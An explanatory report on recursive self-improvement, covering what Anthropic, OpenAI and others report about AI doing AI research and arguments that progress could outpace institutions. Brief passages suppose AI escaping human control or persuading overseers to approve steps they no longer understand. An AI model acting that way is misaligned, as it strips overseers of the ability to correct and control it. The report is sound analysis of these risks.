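# AI systems that help build their successors: what frontier developers report, and whether progress could outrun society's preparations

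## What it means for AI to improve AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor without needing people to do the work, and the successor then does the same. No developer reports a system that can do this yet. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), now give their models a growing share of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

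If AI does the work of building AI, progress might speed up beyond what people can follow. Fortune (2026) described the hope that automated researchers might find new ways to make models follow human intentions, a problem the field calls alignment. It also described many safety specialists' fear that other abilities would improve faster than alignment, until people could no longer control the systems. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on what the work consists of and how much of it a model can do.

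### How developers make a model

A language model begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, set at random. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of tokens, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens a little more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after this stage. It is the average of −log p over the test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

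Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models, so the work is easier to see in a small open model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model of 7.39 billion parameters that two Chinese institutes trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, then on another 600 billion with more reasoning material and longer texts. The team based most of its decisions on small trials. It trained a model about one twenty-fifth the size and used its loss and test results to choose the mix of web pages, code and mathematics. It also trained six designs for how the network should attend to earlier text, on 10 billion tokens each, and compared their loss and speed to choose one.

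Every such trial uses compute, the computing power developers need to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute through better methods and data. The ZGCM-1 team estimated that their design reached a given loss about 4.2 times faster than a standard one. They multiplied four separate gains to get this figure: 1.4 from the attention design, 1.5 from lower-precision arithmetic, 1.8 from a better way of adjusting the parameters and 1.1 from a change in the network's layout. The estimate is rough, and the last factor rests on exploratory runs, but it shows how several modest improvements multiply into a large saving without new chips.

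Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. This stage has done much to turn models that complete text into agents, which are AI models that act over many steps, for example by writing and running code, with limited human direction.

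Throughout, developers also test saved versions of the model for abilities and unsafe behaviour. One widely cited measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, maintains the best-known version of the measure. According to figures Anthropic cites, the horizon for software tasks rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. At 50% reliability, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that the model can be left alone for 12 hours.

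### Where AI can enter the work

Each of these stages follows the same cycle, in which someone has an idea, writes the code to try it, runs the experiment and interprets the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the aim as getting an improvement into a core training run, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole cycle. A model that writes code ten times faster therefore won't necessarily make research ten times faster.

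The time horizon says little about which steps a model can take over. Its tasks leave out much of a researcher's job, such as keeping five projects going at once in a million lines of code with no clear test of success. That gap is the reason for Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which a research group that tracks AI progress broke the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks. The model for the exercise was O*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, but far too broadly to follow automation inside an AI company. Epoch AI's tasks fall into six phases, and a model can contribute to each:

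- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. People still do nearly all of this at OpenAI, where high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications. A model can suggest an experiment for a researcher to accept or reject.
- Build code and datasets. This was the largest use of agents among OpenAI's researchers at the start of 2026.
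- Run training and tests, and keep the hardware and the public service working. An agent can watch a training run, catch a fault and get the run back on course.
- Analyze experiments, models and outside work. A model can compare hundreds of runs and propose an explanation.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions. Epoch AI suggests that some of this may disappear, since AI systems could have other ways than memos of informing each other.

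Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are its own judgment, and it concedes that the whole list could be irrelevant if future systems make progress in ways unlike human research.

The ZGCM-1 team did something similar with its own work. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. The team placed experimentation and monitoring at level 4, meaning that AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set. It placed the design of the architecture and the learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify. Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5. Nine people's ratings of their own work on one small model cannot establish how autonomous AI is at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the differences between tasks are consistent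 with OpenAI's account of agents that write code and monitor runs while people set the priorities.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" describes work that varies widely in ambition. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complained that using the same terms for all of it blurs the differences. Four kinds of self-improvement matter here.

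A model can train on its own outputs. In a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. The gain lasts because training changes the model's parameters, but it is limited by how well the answers can be checked. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training works for code and mathematics but degrades where nobody can verify the answers.

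An agent can rewrite its own tools or code, usually in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, proposes changes to its own program, tests each new version on programming tasks and builds on the versions that work. The underlying model stays the same, so the agent improves by making better use of it.

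AI research automation means AI doing part or all of the work of developing AI. At present, this mostly means assisting human researchers. For example, the ZGCM-1 team had an agent record and summarize the discussion in its regular meetings and pass the resulting tasks to other agents. People held the discussion, so they decided what was worth doing.

Finally, an AI could build its successor alone. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes the closest experiment to this that an outsider can try. He asked a publicly available AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, without help, and then tried out improvements when he asked for them. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, as expected given how little compute an ordinary user has. The experiment shows that an AI can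 carry out the steps, but not that it can produce something better than itself, which remains a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The boundary between AI that assists developers and AI that builds its successor alone is blurry. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, members of Conitzer's working group soon noticed that they meant different things by recursive self-improvement. It is unclear whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps and the process only goes much faster, which Conitzer thinks is already happening, or when people only supply the hardware and approve each step. In the second case, people might keep approving steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that the next one was safe. Der Spiegel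 (2026) reported a stricter test from one expert, who said that a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the rest, whereas people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve.

AI development is recursive when the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). A research organisation of people, AI agents and automatic tests could meet this condition without any program rewriting itself, and a company could give AI more and more of its work without meeting it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reviewed the published experiments and concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The experiments do not yet establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

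### An argument from the 1960s

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought an "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any before. He guessed the date would be 1978.

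Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument the form that people still cite in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a prediction that Vinge later quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

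A machine that fits Good's definition, outdoing every person at every intellectual task, could design a better machine. It is less certain that an intelligence explosion would follow. Each improvement would have to make the next one easy enough to find, and the process would slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than the designers became cleverer. Current models are nowhere near that good at every task, but Epoch AI points out that progress could accelerate well before full automation, because partial help already makes researchers faster.

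For decades the argument remained theoretical because no program could do a machine designer's job. The best-known formal proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, shows the difficulty. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the machine could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would be beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for the messy software of real AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test score instead of a proof to judge changes to its code.

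Language models made that substitution practical. Anthropic reports that its staff began copying short snippets of code from chatbots in 2023, and that agents began writing and editing whole files in 2025. It says agents now run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Running code matters more than writing it, because an agent that runs an experiment can use the resulting error message or loss figure to change something and try again. The trial and error that fills most of a researcher's day therefore no longer has to wait for a person at every step.

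### Use inside the companies

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. If AI speeds up AI research, the effect should appear there first, because staff can use a new model to help build its successor while the public still has the old one. Anthropic's research staff were working with a model called Mythos Preview in March 2026. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, it declined to release the model publicly on the grounds that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

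Outsiders have to infer how AI developers use their own models from limited evidence. OpenAI published a chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on agents rose steeply in late July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He may be right, but the chart alone cannot confirm it. Researchers who survey the field have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues warn that the most advanced practice is visible only through what the companies choose to publish.

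The gap between internal and public models may be small. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, reported that most of the researchers it asked believed companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones. Investors reward a visible lead, which discourages secrecy. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit that studies such scenarios, told the publication that this could change once internal systems drive most of a company's research progress. A developer might then gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling it.

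## What the developers report about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI already speeds up AI development, that people still direct the work, and that no model can yet build its successor alone. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people at the company still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to expand, halt or release a system. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude, its family of models, could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgment about goals.

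Anthropic thinks that in the most likely near future, AI will do most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results. It considers a stall unlikely and finds it plausible that AI systems will build their own successors if current trends continue. OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher that works under human supervision, partly because such a system could also work on alignment. It admits that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

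Both companies also sell coding agents, so they gain commercially if people believe that agents do valuable research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

### The code that Claude writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative figure because its method fails to trace some of Claude's lines, and the untraced lines also include files that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

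Anthropic also counted how many lines of code each engineer merged per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. The article's introduction gives the same eightfold increase relative to the whole period from 2021 to 2025. The two comparisons cannot both be exactly right, since output was already rising in 2025, and Anthropic explains only the comparison with 2024 in detail.

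If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. But Anthropic says that its engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. So the remaining 20% probably includes many lines that Claude or other software wrote, which supports the view that 80% is too low. Readers therefore can't work out from these figures how much code Anthropic's staff still write by hand.

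Anthropic says that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because a count of lines measures quantity over quality. An agent may write 200 lines where a good engineer would have needed 20. Some of the extra code also does things that people would never have got round to. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. By Anthropic's account, this kind of work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes did not save anyone four years. A March poll of Anthropic's research staff also suggested a large gain in output, but the company thinks that estimate was too high as well.

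More code is useful only if it works, so Anthropic had a Claude model judge sessions in which staff used Claude Code. A session counted as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such problem, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

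These rates come from the tasks that staff happened to bring, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can affect them. Engineers who learn what Claude is good at may bring it more suitable problems, which would raise the rate without any change in the model. They may also grow more confident and bring harder problems, which would hide some of the model's improvement.

Code must also be clear enough for another engineer to build on. On this, Anthropic reports mostly staff opinion and few measurements. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but not all of them agree. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This result does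 not include how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

Anthropic's most controlled test covers experiments with a fixed goal. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

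The factor of 52 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Code that engineers have tuned for years can be sped up much less. But every model faces the same task, so the results do show a large improvement within a year. They also put the best model far ahead of a person at this narrow kind of optimization, though people still chose the goal and how to measure success.

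Anthropic's staff describe mixed effects on their own work. One employee said in an internal discussion that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and they realized they had no idea what they had been doing. The company says human code review has become a bottleneck because staff cannot read changes as fast as Claude produces them.

### How much of the research Claude leads

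Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is broader. It covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to update the figures regularly.

The first is an index built on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). In between, AI assists a person, then collaborates with one, then leads. At level 4, "leads", a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI does most of the work. For example, an agent leads if a researcher tells it to find out why a training run has slowed down, then checks its diagnosis and fix. It collaborates if the researcher works through the logs with it and decides what to test at each step.

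By this standard, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, at least collaborated on over 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, a Reuters story. The story put the share that Claude led at 1% in March. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, put it at less than 1% in February. Either way, nearly all of the increase came within about half a year.

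IT之家 also described how Anthropic reached the number. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned a level.

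So Claude did much of the work, gathered the evidence about who did it, and graded that evidence. Using a separate model to grade is a sensible precaution because it can catch careless judgments. It helps less if Claude models tend to overrate or underrate AI's contribution, since the investigator and the grader would then share that bias. Human researchers could check for this by grading a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

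The choice of documents may also make AI's share of the work look larger than it is. Agents leave a full record of what they do, but a researcher who drops a bad idea after ten minutes of thought, or settles a project's direction over lunch, may leave none. A sample of written records could therefore miss some of the work in which people's judgment matters most.

The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret. The 26% figure counts only work that AI leads rather than collaborates on, so it misses progress within each level. If AI was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large number of them into that category by August. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done or how good the results are. Even if AI leads a quarter of a company's research, the other three quarters could still limit the overall pace.

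Anthropic's figures on compute are also hard to interpret. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. KSL reported that Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, which lowers the safety share. According to IT之家, Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share is a poor guide to the company's overall effort on safety. One week is also a short sample. The oversight figures, which cover how many of its agents' actions the company screens and blocks, concern control of the agents more than their output.

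Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its internal data so that they can monitor numbers like these. METR has already carried out one such assessment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic has since made a stronger statement in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the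 automation of research by AI be a plausible cause. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so this statement carries more weight than a blog post would. But a company preparing to sell shares also has good reason to mention anything significant that might happen, and "may" does not commit Anthropic to predicting that it will meet the threshold.

### Agents' hours and researchers' bills

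Both companies also report how much their staff use agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time, for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time was still below total human working hours.

The ratio measures only how long agents run, so it does not mean that every researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues. One agent running around the clock counts as three agent-workdays, even if it spends that time repeating a mistake. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most but not all use of agents.

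Anthropic's ratio is higher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that by August the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Anthropic's ratio covers the whole company, including sales and contracts, and counts interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers its research staff and all the agent time it could track. The difference therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much as OpenAI.

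In the Anthropic study, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison between heavy and light users, because enthusiastic users might have been more productive anyway. But it cannot fully separate the effect of the tools from other changes at a fast-growing company in the same months. The study also found that even staff in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which is itself new work.

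OpenAI also published what its researchers' agents would cost. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November. Even $600 a day would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is on the scale of a salary.

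OpenAI calculated the August amounts at the prices it charges outside customers, so they are not the company's own costs. They can also rise because staff switch to a more expensive model. They do show that researchers use agents unevenly. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used nearly 12 times as much as the median researcher, so a total for the whole organisation may describe a minority of heavy users better than a typical member of staff.

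OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that the median use of Codex, its coding agent, in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The median researcher had used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, so the growth began from a low base. Use was measured in output tokens, the pieces of text that the agent writes, and a long failed attempt also produces many tokens. The increase therefore shows fast adoption but cannot show how much more researchers achieved.

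Two of OpenAI's other measures are closer to research itself. One is the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused some of its training for about two weeks beforehand. But OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal over the period, and researchers with more compute would run more experiments with or without agents.

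The other measure is the number of posts in an internal channel where OpenAI researchers ask for help when they get stuck, which has fallen. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers seem to have decided on their own that, for this kind of problem, asking an agent was quicker than asking a colleague. This is evidence about troubleshooting in particular, which is a real obstacle in daily research but a very different task from choosing what to study.

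### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had made claims about AI's part in its own development before it published any of these measurements. In February 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and called it the company's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI explained that staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. This would count as AI research automation, but it falls well short of a model building its successor, because people ran the project and used the model as a tool. OpenAI gave no figure for how much time this saved.

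OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that he expected the company to have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met this goal, "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as an AI that works under human direction and completes clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still make the hard choices, since someone has to turn a vague question into a well-defined task before the intern can start. OpenAI named no passing success rate and no outside judge, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was or what result would have led the company to say it had missed the goal.

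The evidence OpenAI did publish supports a cautious version of the claim. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and checked whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across task lengths. Yet people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this does not refute the claim, but "automated" should not be taken to mean that staff can leave the system alone.

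In November OpenAI published an update, *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents finish tasks without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main results:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

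In seven months, the share of tasks that agents finished alone doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Agents still finished only about a third of the longer tasks alone, and even those tasks were shorter than the few days of work in the definition of the intern. The tasks are not a random sample of research, because staff choose what to hand over, so the rates could overstate how ready agents are for the tasks that researchers still keep to themselves. The rates also probably understate how much agents help, because an agent that needed a single correction does not count as finishing alone, however useful its work was.

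Estimated success rates also differed by kind of work. EconoTimes reported 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring often means noticing an abnormal number and following a known procedure. Serving code has to be fast and correct across thousands of machines, and an error may appear only under heavy use. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI said in the same month that humans were still central to AI development, and success rates like these support that claim.

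Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, has gone further, telling The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He knows the work well, but he is one employee talking about his employer's product. Senior researchers are also unusually good at giving clear instructions, so the model may be more useful to him than to others. His comparison also leaves out a major purpose of internships, which is to train future researchers.

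OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it is making strong progress and describes a system that would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Such a system would have to do more than a faster intern, because it would need to find promising problems itself and judge when to abandon them. Rising success rates on tasks that people have defined cannot show whether OpenAI is on course for that. The tiny share of planning in what its agents write cannot show this either, since a decision that redirects a whole project may take only a sentence.

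### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind has published less about its researchers' daily use of AI, but the gains it has reported are easier to check. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in May 2025, works on programs that a computer can score. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the agent builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve works on problems that engineers supply, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which applies a similar method to its own code.

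One of those problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's rule for doing this recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. Another was how to speed up a matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, in the code that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide it into smaller pieces that made it 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

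These savings were in systems Google was running, so they mean more than a count of lines or hours. They also form a feedback loop, because Gemini models helped shorten the training of later Gemini models, but the loop is very small. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that the operation had accounted for only about 5% of training time. To save much more, AlphaEvolve would have to find similar gains in many other parts of training. It can look for them only where answers can be scored automatically, and the 2025 results do not show how often it searched and found nothing.

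Other companies have made looser claims. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly for now, but he gave no measurement. The Chinese developer MiniMax said in March 2026 that its model M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow in its reinforcement learning research. Anthropic's 26% measures something different. It covers work in which AI does most of the job under supervision, whereas MiniMax's share of a workflow could include small pieces of help at many steps. The ZGCM-1 team may have given the most detailed Chinese account, in which members rated their own use of AI task by task, but they were building a small open model.

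Some start-ups have made self-improvement their whole purpose. Two former Google researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design better chips, which would then train better AI. This loop is wider than the one at Anthropic or OpenAI because it includes hardware, and slower because a new chip takes many months to manufacture and test. Investors' interest in the idea shows that they think it could be profitable, but it isn't evidence that the loop works.

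Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published nothing comparable to Anthropic's index or OpenAI's record of agents' hours and success rates. This could be because they automate less, have not measured how much they automate, or prefer to keep the numbers from competitors.

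## The case that acceleration would outrun society

At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still direct the research. The worry about AI research automation concerns a later stage, when AI would do most of the work and progress would speed up more than governments, safety researchers and workers could cope with. The argument has six steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research.
2. A developer can run a great many copies of such a system, each of them faster than a person.
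3. The copies produce better AI, which then does better research.
4. AI capabilities therefore rise in months by as much as they would otherwise have risen in years.
5. Laws, safety testing, defences and labour markets still take years to adjust.
6. Dangerous abilities therefore arrive before the means to handle them.

Researchers can test much of this. Experiments can show how much research a model can do, and the supply of chips limits how many copies a company can run. Whether better AI would keep speeding up research is also an empirical question, but people did nearly all the work in the period the data cover, so any answer has to extrapolate. Estimating how fast institutions can adjust takes some judgment, because they have moved at very different speeds in the past. The conclusion requires the most judgment, because the same AI that creates a danger may also help people defend against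 it.

### From capable models to fast progress

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) argues from public test results that AI will soon be able to do most AI research. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, which has them further train small pretrained models. By April 2026, the models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers.

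Much research lacks the clear answers that these tests have. Clark replies that AI has advanced mostly through routine engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Occasionally someone has an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Clark thinks AI that never had such an idea could still advance the field, but more slowly.

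He puts the chance of a model training its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028 but only 30% for 2027, because he doubts AI's creativity. As of May 2026, he had not seen AI produce the kind of unorthodox insight that he thinks the work sometimes needs. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a basic deficiency that people must fix. His forecast will be easy to check, but the 60% is one person's reading of many test results, not a calculation.

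The number of copies matters because human researchers take decades to raise and train. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year at most. They also estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers of fixed ability grow 25-fold each year. That is a 2,400% increase, so they wrote that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort. The trends come from data up to early 2025, and the calculation assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles their total contribution.

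More and better AI researchers would not necessarily make progress accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier. It probably helped Xerox's staff design the next photocopier, but the effect faded almost at once, because a better copier makes an engineer only slightly more productive. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double software performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even, but their estimate depends on disputed growth models.

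Their broader forecast, a century of technological progress within a decade, does not require this kind of acceleration. In their cautious scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches the research effort of all human researchers, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years. Their model requires only about a 600-fold increase for a century's progress in a decade. They raise that requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, and growth in the cautious scenario is still about 1,000 times greater than required.

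The forecast depends on that allowance, which is a rough guess. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, however many AI researchers are ready to analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven for this reason, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development. Uneven progress could still be dangerous. For example, if AI improved cyberattacks much faster than it improved medicine, society would face the threat long before it saw many of the benefits.

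### Institutions that keep their old pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years to show how such a pace would affect decisions. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and far riskier course.

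If technological change sped up, people would still read, argue and learn at their usual speed. For them, a tenfold acceleration would be like living through normal technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, by contrast, the same events would just happen sooner.

Many institutions also have fixed schedules. Elected officials serve for years, and a treaty can take years to negotiate. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates and would need to widen them before AI produced a flood of discoveries. The vaccine example also gives some reason for hope, because approval normally takes far longer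 than a month. Governments can act quickly when they recognise an emergency, so their response to accelerating AI would depend heavily on whether they recognised the emergency in time.

Safety testing faces a further problem if each model trains the next. Clark gives the example of an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Fifty generations would take decades at one a year but less than a year at one a week, which would leave people far less time to make corrections.

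Clark also expects automated research to change the economy. As AI improves, companies would gain more by spending on computers than on staff, and some might eventually run without people. Workers would need time to retrain, and the jobs they trained for might change before they finished. Clark does not estimate how fast this would happen, so the argument about labour markets is less developed than the one about research.

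### Problems that would arrive together

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled could noticeably change how well the future goes. They expect many grand challenges to arrive close together. AI systems with goals of their own might escape human control. Cheaper genetic engineering could help terrorists make new pathogens, and factories could turn out swarms of insect-sized drones that are harder to stop than to build. Governments would have to decide whether some AI systems deserve rights and who may claim resources in space. AI that argues persuasively for any position could make it harder for the public to judge these questions.

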